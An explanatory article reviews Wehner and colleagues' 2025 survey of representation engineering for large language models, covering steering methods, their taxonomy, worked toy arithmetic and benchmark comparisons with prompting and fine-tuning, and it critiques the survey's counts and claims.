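# The 2025 survey of representation engineering by Wehner and colleagues

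## What the survey is and how it was made

Representation engineering is a family of methods for controlling a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, by changing how the model encodes an idea internally. An engineer finds the pattern that appears inside the model when a text involves, for example, honesty, and then strengthens or weakens it. Research on these methods began to grow quickly in 2023. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 130 papers to sort the methods, compare them with older ways of controlling models and list their remaining problems.

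### Steering a model from the inside

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it. The model uses the list from the last layer to predict the next token, adds a token to the text and starts again.

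The intermediate lists of numbers are the model's activations, which differ from text to text. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, each list has 1,600 entries. The weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every text.

Prompting changes only the model's input, for instance by adding an instruction to answer honestly. Fine-tuning continues the training. Developers supply examples of the outputs they want and adjust the weights until the model produces them. Steering acts directly on how the model encodes honesty, so it requires someone to know what that encoding is, which the other two methods do not. Wehner and colleagues report that steering often controls behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning.

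The survey's worked example, adapted from earlier research, is about honesty. A researcher gives the model a set of inputs, some telling it to be honest and others telling it to lie, and records the activations for both. She then subtracts the "lying" activations from the "honest" ones. The result is a vector, a list of numbers as long as the activations, that points from dishonesty towards honesty. She uses this vector as a target for training a LoRA module, a small set of extra weights attached to the model, so that the model's activations move in the honest direction. A simpler option is to leave the weights unchanged and add the vector to the activations each time the model runs.

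Wehner and colleagues call the vector in this example a concept operator, which is an object, usually a vector, that stands for the model's representation of a concept. The steering function is the operation that applies it. A "concept" here is any feature a person can understand, including behaviours, tasks, people, pieces of knowledge and personality traits.

As the LoRA version shows, steering can involve changing weights. It differs from ordinary fine-tuning because the training targets an already identified representation. Changing activations and changing weights are not always distinct, since in some layers adding a fixed vector to the activations is mathematically the same as changing one of the layer's constants. Wehner and colleagues prefer the name "representation engineering" to the common alternative "activation steering" because it covers both kinds of change.

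Most explanations of why adding a list of numbers can make a model more honest start from the linear representation hypothesis. An activation with 1,600 entries can be treated as a point in a space with 1,600 dimensions. According to the hypothesis, a model encodes each concept as a direction in that space, and the distance the activations reach along that direction gives the concept's intensity. If that is right, adding the honesty vector increases honesty and subtracting it reduces honesty. The first steering methods relied on this hypothesis, but researchers still dispute it, and some newer methods are based on more complicated shapes.

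### Where the field came from

Researchers had already found directions in the internal representations of image generators that corresponded to smiles. Others had found vectors that could make a language model produce a chosen sentence, but each new vector needed its own optimisation run. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) removed that step in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Their method, activation addition, needs only a pair of prompts. To make a model more affectionate, they run it on "Love" and on "Hate", subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer, multiply the difference by a strength setting and add the result to the activations for a new prompt. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love.

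That example was hand-picked, but they also measured the effect. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL steered the output to weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 2%. Reducing toxic language was harder. Steering the OPT model lowered its average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while its disfluency score rose from 8.9 to 13.8.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied truthfulness in LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. They trained probes, small classifiers that take activations as input, to tell true answers from false ones. Each probe used a single attention head, one of the many components that move information between tokens. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on answers it had not seen. The model's accuracy when writing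 its own answers was about 40 points lower, so information about correctness was present inside the model but was not reaching the output.

Their intervention takes the heads with the most accurate probes and shifts their activations in the truthful direction at every token the model writes. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the share of truthful answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Li and colleagues use "truth" to mean avoiding popular misconceptions, and they note a trade-off with helpfulness, since a model can stay truthful by declining to comment. They also trained a second probe restricted to directions at right angles to the first, and it still beat chance. So a single direction does not fully capture truth in this model, which fits a little awkwardly with the simplest reading of the linear hypothesis.

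It is not obvious which of the two methods came first. Li and colleagues' paper appeared in June 2023 and Turner and colleagues' in August. But Li and colleagues cite Turner's work, which had begun as a series of blog posts. Turner and colleagues describe the two methods as independent.

Zou, Phan and colleagues named the field in *Representation Engineering* (October 2023). They presented it as a counterproposal to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a neural network from the bottom up by tracing circuits of individual neurons and their connections. Zou and colleagues wanted to work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity spread across many neurons. They borrowed the contrast from neuroscience, where some researchers explain thought through the wiring between cells and others through the activity of whole populations of cells.

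Zou and colleagues criticize the circuits approach because finding a circuit takes a great deal of manual work. They also consider a purely circuit-based account incompatible with the fact that some networks keep functioning when researchers remove entire layers. This second objection seems weaker, because a network with redundant circuits would also survive the loss of a layer.

They instead offered "reading", which locates a representation and can monitor it, and "control", which changes it. Their main case was honesty, where their methods raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points over the unaided model. They also applied the approach to power-seeking, emotion, bias and memorised text, among other things. This breadth probably did as much as any single result to make the work look like a field.

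### The authors and their questions

Jan Wehner, the survey's lead author, had already written an introductory post, *An Introduction to Representation Engineering*, in which he said he was no expert and had spent about three weeks on the topic. He defined the field by its use of linear directions and direct intervention on activations, and distinguished it from methods that edit weights. The survey's broader definition includes concept operators that are matrices as well as vectors, and changes to weights if they serve to steer a representation.

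Wehner and Mario Fritz work at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. Their co-authors are Sahar Abdelnabi of Microsoft, Daniel Tan of University College London and David Krueger of Mila and the University of Montreal. The five researchers posted the first version of the survey on 27 February 2025. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* then appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, which lists it with a "Survey Certification". CISPA gives the publication date as 24 September 2025. A fifth and final version followed in October. Wehner also published a plain-language summary, *Open Challenges in Representation Engineering*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

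The survey addresses seven questions: what representation engineering is, which methods exist and how they differ, what people have used them for, how they compare with other ways of controlling a model, why they work, what their strengths and weaknesses are, and what researchers should do next. For the first two, Wehner and colleagues propose a common framework that divides every method into identifying, operationalising and controlling a representation.

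Wehner and colleagues call their paper the first comprehensive survey of the field. The dates make that doubtful, because Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) submitted their own survey of representation engineering on 24 February 2025, three days earlier. That gap is too small to matter much, and the two teams could hardly have taken account of each other's work. But the final version of Wehner and colleagues' survey, more than seven months later, still includes the claim, along with a statement that no dedicated survey of the area exists, which was wrong by then. The claim to be first can hold only if the earlier survey doesn't count as comprehensive, and the two surveys are comprehensive about different things.

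Like Zou and colleagues, Bartoszcze and colleagues cover both reading a model's activations and changing its behaviour. They give a long section to probes that only read activations, including probes for hallucination, social bias and a model's uncertainty. Wehner and colleagues leave out work that never tries to change behaviour. They also leave out activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another input and which Bartoszcze and colleagues include. Bartoszcze and colleagues rate about forty methods by performance, judging among other things whether later research had shown a method to be less effective and how widely its inventors had tested it. Wehner and colleagues instead count the results of published experiments that compare methods directly, which relies less on the surveyors' judgement.

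### Search and selection

The search began with the three papers by Turner, Li and Zou and their colleagues. Wehner and colleagues looked for work that cites them, then ran keyword searches, and finally checked the citations of the relevant papers they had found. The keyword searches paired "Activation Steering", "Representation Engineering", "Concept Activation Vectors" or "Linear Probe + Steering" with "Language Model", "LLM" or "Neural Network". To be included, a paper had to meet five criteria.

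| A paper had to | This excludes |
|---|---|
| work with large language models | steering vectors for image generators |
| identify how the model represents a concept | work that only trains the network |
| control the model's behaviour | work that only interprets the model |
| find the representation after training | retraining a network so that it forms a desired representation |
| steer intermediate representations | shifting the token embeddings at the start or the output scores at the end |

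These are sensible boundaries, though the starting points and search terms favour work that uses the field's own vocabulary. The search terms do not include sparse autoencoders, for example, which are networks trained without labels to break activations into many features, few of them active at once. Papers on steering with them had to be found through citations. Wehner and colleagues also do not name a database or say how many papers they rejected, so nobody could repeat the search exactly.

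Wehner and colleagues ran their literature search in September 2024, and its systematic coverage ends at 31 August 2024. They include many later papers but do not claim to have found all of them. The October 2025 version therefore gives a complete picture of the field only as it stood fourteen months earlier. This gap matters because, by their own account, the field had produced over 100 papers in a single year.

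Wehner and colleagues drafted their taxonomy after a partial first reading, then classified each paper during a full second reading. They noted the method, the concepts people had managed or failed to steer, the models, the sample sizes and any comparison with another technique. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to help extract these details. It sometimes saved time, but they did not consider it reliable enough, so they read every paper themselves and confirmed its answers before using them.

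### What the papers have in common

The statistics on the field cover 87 papers from before the cutoff, a smaller set than the survey as a whole. Of these, 60 mainly try to improve the methods, 22 apply them to a problem, and only 3 aim to evaluate them. So most of the evidence that a given method works comes from the people who proposed it. Academics alone wrote 58 of the papers, industry researchers alone wrote 8, and the two groups wrote 19 together. Both breakdowns total 85, and Wehner and colleagues do not account for the other two papers.

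Most papers used 100 to 1,000 examples to identify a concept, which is little data for machine learning. Three of them found that steering improved with more examples, and one, using an unsupervised method, found no such relationship.

Of 229 experiments, 164 used base models, which had not been trained on human preferences, and 65 used preference-tuned models. Commercial chatbots are preference-tuned, so it would be useful to know whether results from base models carry over to them. Two papers found that steering has a larger effect on base models, and two found no clear pattern.

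Most of the models had between 3 and 10 billion parameters, and eight of the ten most popular were Llama models or derived from them. Only one team, at Anthropic, could experiment on a proprietary state-of-the-art model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Four papers compared models of different sizes within the same family, and none found a clear relationship between size and how well steering works. That is mildly encouraging, but four papers are little evidence, and Wehner and colleagues leave open how well steering works on the largest and most capable models.

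## How the taxonomy divides steering methods

The methods in the survey look quite unlike one another. Some researchers subtract one average from another, some run an optimisation, and some train a second network on an enormous collection of activations. Wehner and colleagues fit them all into a pipeline with two steps. They write the identification step as

RI(M, S) → o

M is the model and S is a set of texts. Some of the texts may exemplify the concept, some may be counterexamples or neutral, and for some nobody may know how they relate to it. The result, o, is the concept operator. They write the control step as

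RC(F, o, M, x) → y

Here x is a new input, F is the steering function and y is the steered output, which should fit the concept better than the unsteered output would. F is only a mathematical operation. RC also covers where in the model and at which tokens to apply F.

The survey's abstract lists identification, operationalization and control as three parts. Operationalization is the engineer's assumption about geometry, which determines what kind of object o is, rather than a step between the other two. An engineer who thinks honesty is a direction will look for a vector, while one who thinks it is a cloud of points with a characteristic shape will want a matrix. She has to choose before identification starts, and her choice limits which steering functions she can use. *Open Challenges in Representation Engineering*, the survey's plain-language summary, calls all three "aspects" of a pipeline,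 which is a better word for them.

### Three ways to find the operator

In **input reading**, the engineer gives the model two contrasting sets of texts, records its activations and computes the operator from them. The texts can come from an existing dataset, from people or from another language model. Generating them with a model is quick but may bring in that model's biases and errors. Pairs that differ only in the concept work best because they isolate it. In one common format, each text contains a question, two answers labelled A and B, and the letter of one answer. Researchers have to shuffle the answers, or the operator may partly encode the letter.

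Suppose activations had two entries instead of thousands. Two honest texts produce (3,1) and (5,3), and two dishonest texts produce (1,1) and (1,3). The averages are (4,2) for the honest texts and (1,2) for the dishonest ones, so the difference-in-means vector is (3,0). The honest texts have a higher first entry, and the second entry has the same average in both groups.

A researcher could instead train a linear probe on the four points and use its weights as the operator. The boundary with the widest margin is the vertical line where the first entry equals 2, so the weights would also point along the first axis. But they would not contain the distance between the two groups, which is 3 here. Im and Li (2025), whom Wehner and colleagues cite, criticize probes for this reason.

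The other popular calculation is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Researchers apply it to the differences between paired activations and keep the first component. Pairing (3,1) with (1,1) and (5,3) with (1,3) gives the differences (2,0) and (4,0), which vary only along the first axis. Swapping the partners changes the differences to (2,−2) and (4,2). Their average is still (3,0), but the direction of greatest variation is now (1,2). Im and Li object that this direction need not capture the shift from negative to positive examples, and in this case it doesn't. The pairing does not affect difference-in-means, which has performed best in most published comparisons.

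Bartoszcze and colleagues describe the whole field in terms of contrasting inputs. In Wehner and colleagues' taxonomy, that covers only this first family.

In **output optimization**, the engineer begins with the outputs she wants and trains an operator until the model produces them. The model's weights stay frozen. In each round she steers the model with the current operator, scores the result and adjusts the operator to improve the score:

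o = argmin L(M(F(A, o)))

A stands for the activations, and L is a loss that is lower for better outputs. L may be computed from the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, or from the gap in log-probability between a desired and an undesired answer. Some researchers ask a language model whether the output fits the concept and use its probabilities for "yes" and "no". An early method trained a separate vector for each input, but those vectors failed on other inputs. Later researchers averaged such vectors or trained a single vector on many examples.

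This formula includes the steering function F, although RI(M, S) does not. The two steps are therefore less separate here than the framework suggests, because the engineer finds an operator that works with one particular way of applying it. There is also less reason to think that the operator is the model's representation of the concept. If the later layers of the toy model produced an honest answer whenever the first entry was far enough above the second, training would favour a vector like (1,−1), which lowers the second entry even though the honest and dishonest texts have the same average there. That vector might steer very well, but it would be odd to call it the model's representation of honesty.

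**Unsupervised feature learning** starts without a target concept. Researchers collect activations from a large body of general text, train a network to find recurring features in them, and then work out what each feature means. The network is usually a sparse autoencoder, which converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activation from that list. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once.

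An autoencoder's list of features is longer than the list of numbers in an activation because models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features overlap. In two dimensions, for example, an autoencoder might learn the three directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), and could then describe the activation (2,2) with the third alone.

Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, often using a language model to read them, or by increasing the feature and seeing how the output changes. Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that the contexts in which a feature is active do not always predict its effect, so the two methods can disagree. The features also may not include the concept an engineer wants, such as honesty.

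Wehner and colleagues put one other method, deep causal transcoding, in this family. It searches for vectors that cause large and predictable changes at a later layer when added at an early one. It needs far less text than a sparse autoencoder, and its developers hope to use it to uncover hidden behaviours such as backdoors.

### Vectors and matrices

Most operators are single vectors. Some methods use one vector for each attention head, and others use one for each aspect of a concept, since a concept like truthfulness may have several.

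A matrix can also record how the entries of an activation vary together. In the toy data, the honest activations lie on a rising diagonal, so a higher first entry goes with a higher second entry, while the dishonest ones lie on a vertical line. The vector (3,0) contains neither pattern. Postmus and Abreu (2024) treat a concept as a fuzzy cluster and use a matrix that describes its main directions and how widely it spreads along each. Spectral editing of activations, another method in the survey, uses one matrix for how activations vary with positive examples and another for how they vary with negative examples, then keeps the positive directions and removes the negative ones.

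Matrices are much bigger than vectors. For activations with 1,600 entries, a vector has 1,600 numbers and a square matrix has 2.56 million. Some methods use both, with the matrix representing a concept's spread and the vector representing its centre.

### Steering functions

Now let the toy model process a new text and produce the activation a = (2,4), with o = (3,0) as before. The most popular steering function is addition:

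a + λo

The number λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.5, the activation becomes (3.5, 4). Addition also makes the activation longer, so some researchers scale the activation back to its original length to protect the quality of the text. This gives roughly (2.9, 3.4), which also lowers the second entry.

Rejection removes the concept instead of adjusting it:

a − ((a·o)/(o·o))o

The dot product a·o is 2×3 + 4×0 = 6, and o·o is 9. The formula therefore subtracts two thirds of (3,0) from (2,4), which leaves (0,4). The length of o cancels out, so there is no strength to tune. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives a scaling function, which turns (2,4) into (4,4). Unlike addition, scaling only amplifies a component the activation already has, so it would leave (0,4) unchanged.

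Affine maps are more general:

Ma + v

M is a matrix and v is a vector. Addition is the case where M leaves everything unchanged and v is λo, and rejection is a case where v is zero. Choosing both M and v freely helps when two groups differ in shape as well as position. Adding the whole of (3,0) to the two dishonest activations moves them to (4,1) and (4,3). Their average now matches that of the honest texts, but they still lie on a vertical line. An affine map that replaces the first entry with the sum of both entries plus 1, and keeps the second entry, sends them to (3,1) and (5,3), exactly where the honest activations are. MiMiC, a method by Singh and colleagues (2024), matches both the average and the covariance of the two groups while changing the activations as little as possible. The aim is to keep a linear probe from telling the groups apart.

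Other functions rotate the activation so that it keeps its length, or move it into a different space for editing and then back.

An engineer can also edit the weights directly. Weight orthogonalization changes a matrix W that writes to the model's running list of activations:

W − ooᵀW

Afterwards, W can no longer write in the direction o. Wehner and colleagues give this formula without mentioning that o must have length 1. With o = (1,0), the formula sets the first row of W to zero, as intended. With o = (3,0), it would multiply that row by −8, which reverses the concept and makes it much stronger. The edit also affects only this matrix. Since every layer adds to the same list, other matrices can still write in that direction unless the engineer edits them too.

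### Where and when to steer

Engineers can steer one layer or many. They can target the residual stream (the activations passed from layer to layer), the output of individual attention heads, or other components. They often choose the location by experiment, for example by measuring where a probe is most accurate or where steering has the largest effect.

Steering methods also differ in when they intervene. Some researchers steer at every token the model writes. Others steer only at the last token of the prompt and rely on the effect carrying through the answer, and others steer just before the token that contains a prediction. Steering at every token tends to have a stronger effect but does more damage to the model's other abilities.

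Most steering functions use the same setting for every input, including any that need no steering. A growing number of methods adapt the setting to the input. Several compare the activation with the steering vector using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and equals 1 when the directions match. In the toy example, the honest activations score 0.95 and 0.86 against (3,0), the dishonest ones score 0.71 and 0.32, and the new one scores 0.45. A rule to steer only below 0.8 would change the new activation and leave the honest ones unchanged. Other methods use a probe to decide whether to steer, or vary the strength according to how much steering changes the model's predictions.

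### Where the best-known methods fit

Wehner and colleagues classify eight prototypical methods, which they selected for variety, favoring highly cited work. Six of the eight show most of that variety.

| Method | Identification | Operator | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | Input reading, with difference-in-means | One vector | Add it to the activations |
| Inference-time intervention | Input reading, with probes | One vector per chosen attention head | Add each to its head's activations |
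| LoRRA | Input reading, with principal components | One vector | Train extra weights to imitate adding it |
| BiPO | Output optimization on preferred and rejected answers | One vector | Add it to the activations |
| Sparse-autoencoder steering | Unsupervised feature learning | One feature direction | Strengthen or weaken the feature |
| LoReFT | Output optimization on examples of a task | Two matrices and a vector | Edit activations with a trained adapter |

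CAA is the simplest of these, and the toy example with addition follows it exactly. The survey's honesty example with the LoRA module uses LoRRA, from Zou and colleagues' 2023 paper. BiPO trains its vector in both directions at once, so that adding it makes the preferred answers more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely.

The survey's entry for inference-time intervention is a little too narrow. It lists the probe's weights as the operator, but Li and colleagues also tested difference-in-means, the vector between the average true and average false activations. They shift each chosen head's activations by ασθ, where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the strength. Scaling by σ makes the shift larger for heads whose activations vary more along θ. In the toy data, σ along the first axis is about 1.66, so α = 1 would move (2,4) to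 (3.66,4).

Steering with a sparse autoencoder requires converting each activation into features, changing one and converting the result back, and the conversion is never perfect. Some researchers therefore use the autoencoder to improve a steering vector from another family of methods. Conmy and Nanda (2024) split a steering vector into features and removed the ones that seemed unrelated to the concept. This was hard, partly because steering vectors contain negative amounts of some features, which the autoencoder cannot express.

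### Why such simple edits work

Wehner and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that a little arithmetic can change high-level behaviour without breaking the model. One reason they suggest is that models already seem to represent concepts such as refusal and honesty, so steering only has to find and promote those representations. Another is that the representations have a structure. If concepts are directions, adding a vector is the right operation.

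Networks also keep working after small random changes to their activations. Wehner and colleagues suggest this may come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random. Because the operator comes from the network's own earlier activations, the steered activations may also stay within their normal range. Finally, Wehner and colleagues compare activations to variables in a running program, where changing a variable changes everything the program later computes from it.

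These explanations are plausible, but Wehner and colleagues do not test them against one another. The argument from directions is partly circular because they use the linear representation hypothesis to explain why steering works and count the success of steering as evidence for the hypothesis. The hypothesis has some independent support from linear probes, which can detect many concepts, and from models trained on board games, in which researchers have found linear representations of the pieces. However, researchers have also found non-linear features in language models.

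The argument about the normal range applies much better to input reading than to output optimization. BiPO, for example, finds its vector by gradient descent on the model's answers, so the vector need not resemble any difference between real activations.

### Cases at the boundary

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output can be the same as changing the layer's bias. If a layer computes Wx + b, adding λo to its output gives Wx + (b + λo), the same result as changing the bias to b + λo. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes steering vectors as a learned bias added to the activations. Rejection, which removes the o component from Wx, has the same effect as orthogonalizing W.

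These equivalences have limits. The tutorial *Implementing activation steering* notes that the bias trick can be used only in certain parts of a transformer. The distinction also still holds for adaptive methods. A bias applies to every token of every text, so it cannot reproduce steering that acts only on the last token of a prompt or only when a probe detects a problem.

LoReFT is harder to classify because it is also a fine-tuning method. Its developers train a small adapter on examples of the desired output, much as they would train a LoRA module. Wehner and colleagues place such methods on a spectrum between representation engineering and fine-tuning. The form of the edit does not separate the two categories, since a LoRA module also changes activations. Stanford NLP's *On representation steering* describes the module as two matrices whose product forms an update to the activations.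 The module also adds little computation when the model runs, about 0.003% in the worked estimate for a model with 7 billion parameters.

The remaining requirement is that a method identify a representation of the concept instead of only training the network. LoReFT meets this requirement if a trained adapter counts as an operator, but then it is hard to say why a LoRA module trained on the same examples would not. This choice affects the survey's comparison of representation engineering with fine-tuning, because Wehner and colleagues count LoReFT and BiPO as representation engineering.

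Some unlearning methods fit even less well. To make a model lose dangerous knowledge or stop producing harmful text, developers train its weights until its activations on harmful inputs resemble random noise. Wehner and colleagues include these methods, which they say do not rely on a concept operator, even though their definitions of control and of a weight steering function both require an operator.

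These methods don't satisfy the survey's own definition of representation engineering, but they are closely related to it because, like LoRRA, they target activations rather than outputs. That is a better argument for including them than the claim that the harmful texts implicitly identify the representation. If that claim were enough, ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts would also qualify, and the criterion is supposed to exclude it.

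## How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

An engineer who wants to steer a model has to decide which operator, steering function, layer and strength to use. She might also ask whether to steer at all, since writing a prompt is easier. Wehner and colleagues gathered published experiments on both questions, and other researchers have run larger controlled tests.

### Which steering methods work best

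Seven papers compared ways of turning two sets of activations into a vector, and difference-in-means did best in six of them. Probe weights usually came next. Principal component analysis tended to do worse, as did contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction without labels. In Im and Li's comparison, difference-in-means was best on multiple-choice questions and matched probes on long answers, but it did the most harm on inputs where the model already behaved as desired.

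Many of the other comparisons come from researchers testing their own methods. Several papers that propose steering with matrices report that it works better than steering with vectors, though it sometimes takes more computation or produces worse text. Zou and colleagues found that a matrix worked only slightly better than a vector, and that a vector recomputed for each input clearly beat the matrix. Non-linear versions of spectral editing and inference-time intervention outperformed the linear originals, though the non-linear version of inference-time intervention reduced capabilities more.

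Several teams report that their output-optimization method beats input reading. Wehner and colleagues know of no input-reading paper that claims the reverse, probably because its proponents did not test it against output optimization. In the two comparisons that Wehner and colleagues consider unbiased, input reading was better for sentiment and output optimization was better for concrete topics.

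Wehner and colleagues answer "unclear" to many of the remaining questions, including which prompt format to use, which component to steer and whether to change weights or activations. The best steering function is also unclear. Two papers found alternatives that worked better than addition, and a third found addition more effective than projection but more damaging.

Wehner and colleagues advise steering many layers, though they knew of no experiment that proved this advice right. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) have since provided evidence for it in *Steer Like the LLM*. They steered three open models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, adjusting the strength until the text was as coherent as text from a prompted model. Vectors added at a single layer scored 57, 50 and 49 out of 100 for the trait on the three models, while vectors trained jointly for all layers scored 96, 91 and 84.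 The advice therefore looks right, at least for jointly trained vectors.

In the same tests, a difference-in-means vector at one layer scored only 29, 30 and 35. So the method does well compared with other quick calculations, but not compared with vectors found by optimization.

### The survey's count

Wehner and colleagues compared steering with prompting, fine-tuning and decoding-based methods. Decoding-based methods shift next-token probabilities without changing the activations, often by contrasting the predictions of two models. For each comparison, the survey counted each paper once, according to whether its steering method or the alternative controlled the concept better. It averaged results over tasks and used the strongest alternative if a paper tested several of one kind. Where possible, it also recorded which method preserved more of the model's general capabilities.

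| Steering compared with | Control: better / equal / worse | Capabilities retained: better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 18 / 0 / 7 | 4 / 1 / 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 18 / 3 / 5 | 8 / 2 / 1 |
| Decoding-based methods | 5 / 0 / 2 | 3 / 0 / 0 |

These totals differ slightly from those in the survey's text. Wehner and colleagues write that steering beats prompting in 75% of the 24 papers that compare them, but the entries for control add up to 25 papers, which makes the share 72%. They write that steering beats fine-tuning in 72% of 25 papers, but the entries add up to 26, which makes the share 69%.

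The incomplete list of papers in the appendix is a bigger problem than those small slips. Wehner and colleagues list the papers so that others can reproduce the count, but the prompting list has only 20 entries, one of them a repeat. It omits *AxBench* by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a large benchmark, and the original paper on inference-time intervention, both of which the survey cites elsewhere as cases where prompting did better. Readers therefore cannot work out which papers make up the seven losses.

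Steering outperformed fine-tuning in every comparison that used fewer than 500 training examples, which Wehner and colleagues take as weak evidence that steering needs less data. Four papers tested steering combined with prompting, fine-tuning or decoding, and in all four the combination controlled the model better than either method alone. The survey's text and appendix agree on only three of these four papers. Researchers typically combined methods when steering alone had not beaten the baseline.

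Wehner and colleagues conclude that steering tends to control models more effectively than prompting and fine-tuning do, and reduces text quality less. They also caution that most of the comparisons come from papers about steering, "biasing the results in favor of RepE" (representation engineering). They do not repeat this warning in the survey's conclusion.

### Why a count cannot settle the question

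The bias could be large, because a team that has spent months on a steering method may put much less effort into the prompt it is compared with. For the seven most commonly steered concepts, such as truthfulness and toxicity, the survey records 83 successful experiments and only 2 failures. Wehner and colleagues tell readers to view that success rate critically, because researchers are less likely to publish failed experiments. They also note that neutral evaluations often find weaknesses that a method's inventors did not report.

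There is even less evidence on how steering affects a model's general capabilities. Only 35% of papers report this, and only seven of the comparisons with prompting do. Steering did better in four of those seven, tied in one and did worse in two, which is too few to conclude much. Wehner and colleagues list low impact on capabilities among the advantages of steering, and loss of capabilities among its weaknesses. They describe the loss as "rather small" but note that it grows with the strength of the intervention, and that steered models can become worse at following instructions and write less varied text.

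A count also leaves out the size of each result, so a paper in which steering wins narrowly on one task has the same weight as one in which it loses badly on 500 concepts. Finally, the fine-tuning figures depend on the decision to classify LoReFT and BiPO as steering.

### AxBench

A fairer test would give every method the same concepts, data and scoring. Wu and colleagues built one around short descriptions of concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features. They tested two layers in each of two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 72 training responses that expressed it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary ones. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept.

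Each steered model then answered ordinary requests unrelated to the concept. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. Wu and colleagues used half of the requests to choose the steering strength for each method and concept, and the other half to score the methods.

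| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting scored clearly highest on average, but its lead depended on the model. It scored about 0.7 on the 2B model, roughly level with LoReFT, and 1.07 on the 9B model, where LoReFT stayed below 0.8. Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1 came closest to the baselines, and the others were far behind. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. For every method, increasing the strength made the answers less relevant.

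Whether steering lost to fine-tuning in Wu and colleagues' experiment depends on how LoReFT is classified. Wu and colleagues put it among the fine-tuning baselines, so in their account steering lost. In the survey's taxonomy, LoReFT is a steering method, and it beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The experiment could therefore count for either side in the survey's tally.

Wehner and colleagues also misreport one result. They write that prompting was better at both steering and detecting concepts, but difference-in-means, probes and ReFT-r1 all detected concepts slightly better, with scores of about 0.94 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probe was among the best detectors but was nearly useless for steering.

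The low score for sparse autoencoders may be partly due to poor labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions of features often capture individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with a supervised procedure and got close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. This was a large improvement, though LoRA scored well below prompting.

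Wehner and colleagues mainly object that AxBench's concepts are all of one type. The benchmark tests whether a narrow, concrete topic appears in the text, which is also easy to request in a prompt.

### Steering that imitates a prompt

Like steering, a prompt changes a model's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte measured this change by running a model on the same answer with and without a steering prompt and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others. By contrast, most steering methods add the same vector with the same strength at every token.

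Heyman and Vandeputte therefore let the strength depend on the activation. Their method, called prompt steering replacement or PSR, changes an activation a to

a + αλ(a)z, where λ(a) = max(0, w·a + b)

Here z is the steering vector and α sets the overall strength. The parameters w and b determine how much steering each token receives. For example, with w = (−1,0) and b = 3, the toy activation (2,4) from earlier gets λ = 1, and the honest activation (5,3) gets λ = 0. One way to train the method is to adjust w, b and z until the steered activations resemble the prompted ones. The version that does this at every layer is called A-PSR.

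On the three personality traits, A-PSR beat prompting in all three models at equal coherence, by about one point in the two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7) and by twelve points in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering all layers with a constant strength did nearly as well overall and beat prompting in two of the models. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from steering every layer and imitating prompted activations, and less from varying the strength by token.

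A-PSR also beat prompting on AxBench when Heyman and Vandeputte tested it at layer 20. It scored 0.871 against 0.731 on the 2B model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the 9B model. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2B model they were also noticeably less relevant. HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce the steering vector, had already scored slightly higher than prompting on both models.

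Instructions about format and language were harder. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting for a given format was 85.7% accurate, while the best steering method reached 71.9%. The results on three other models were closer, and steering scored higher on two of them. Some of these instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, and a single vector for "multiple sections" cannot encode that number. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the instructions with such details, A-PSR scored higher than prompting on three of the four models.

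Combining prompting and steering worked better than either alone. Adding single-layer PSR to the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% on Phi-3-mini and from 61.8% to 85.5% on Mistral-7B, while coherence fell by about two and six points, respectively. These results are much better evidence for the survey's finding on combinations than the original four papers provided.

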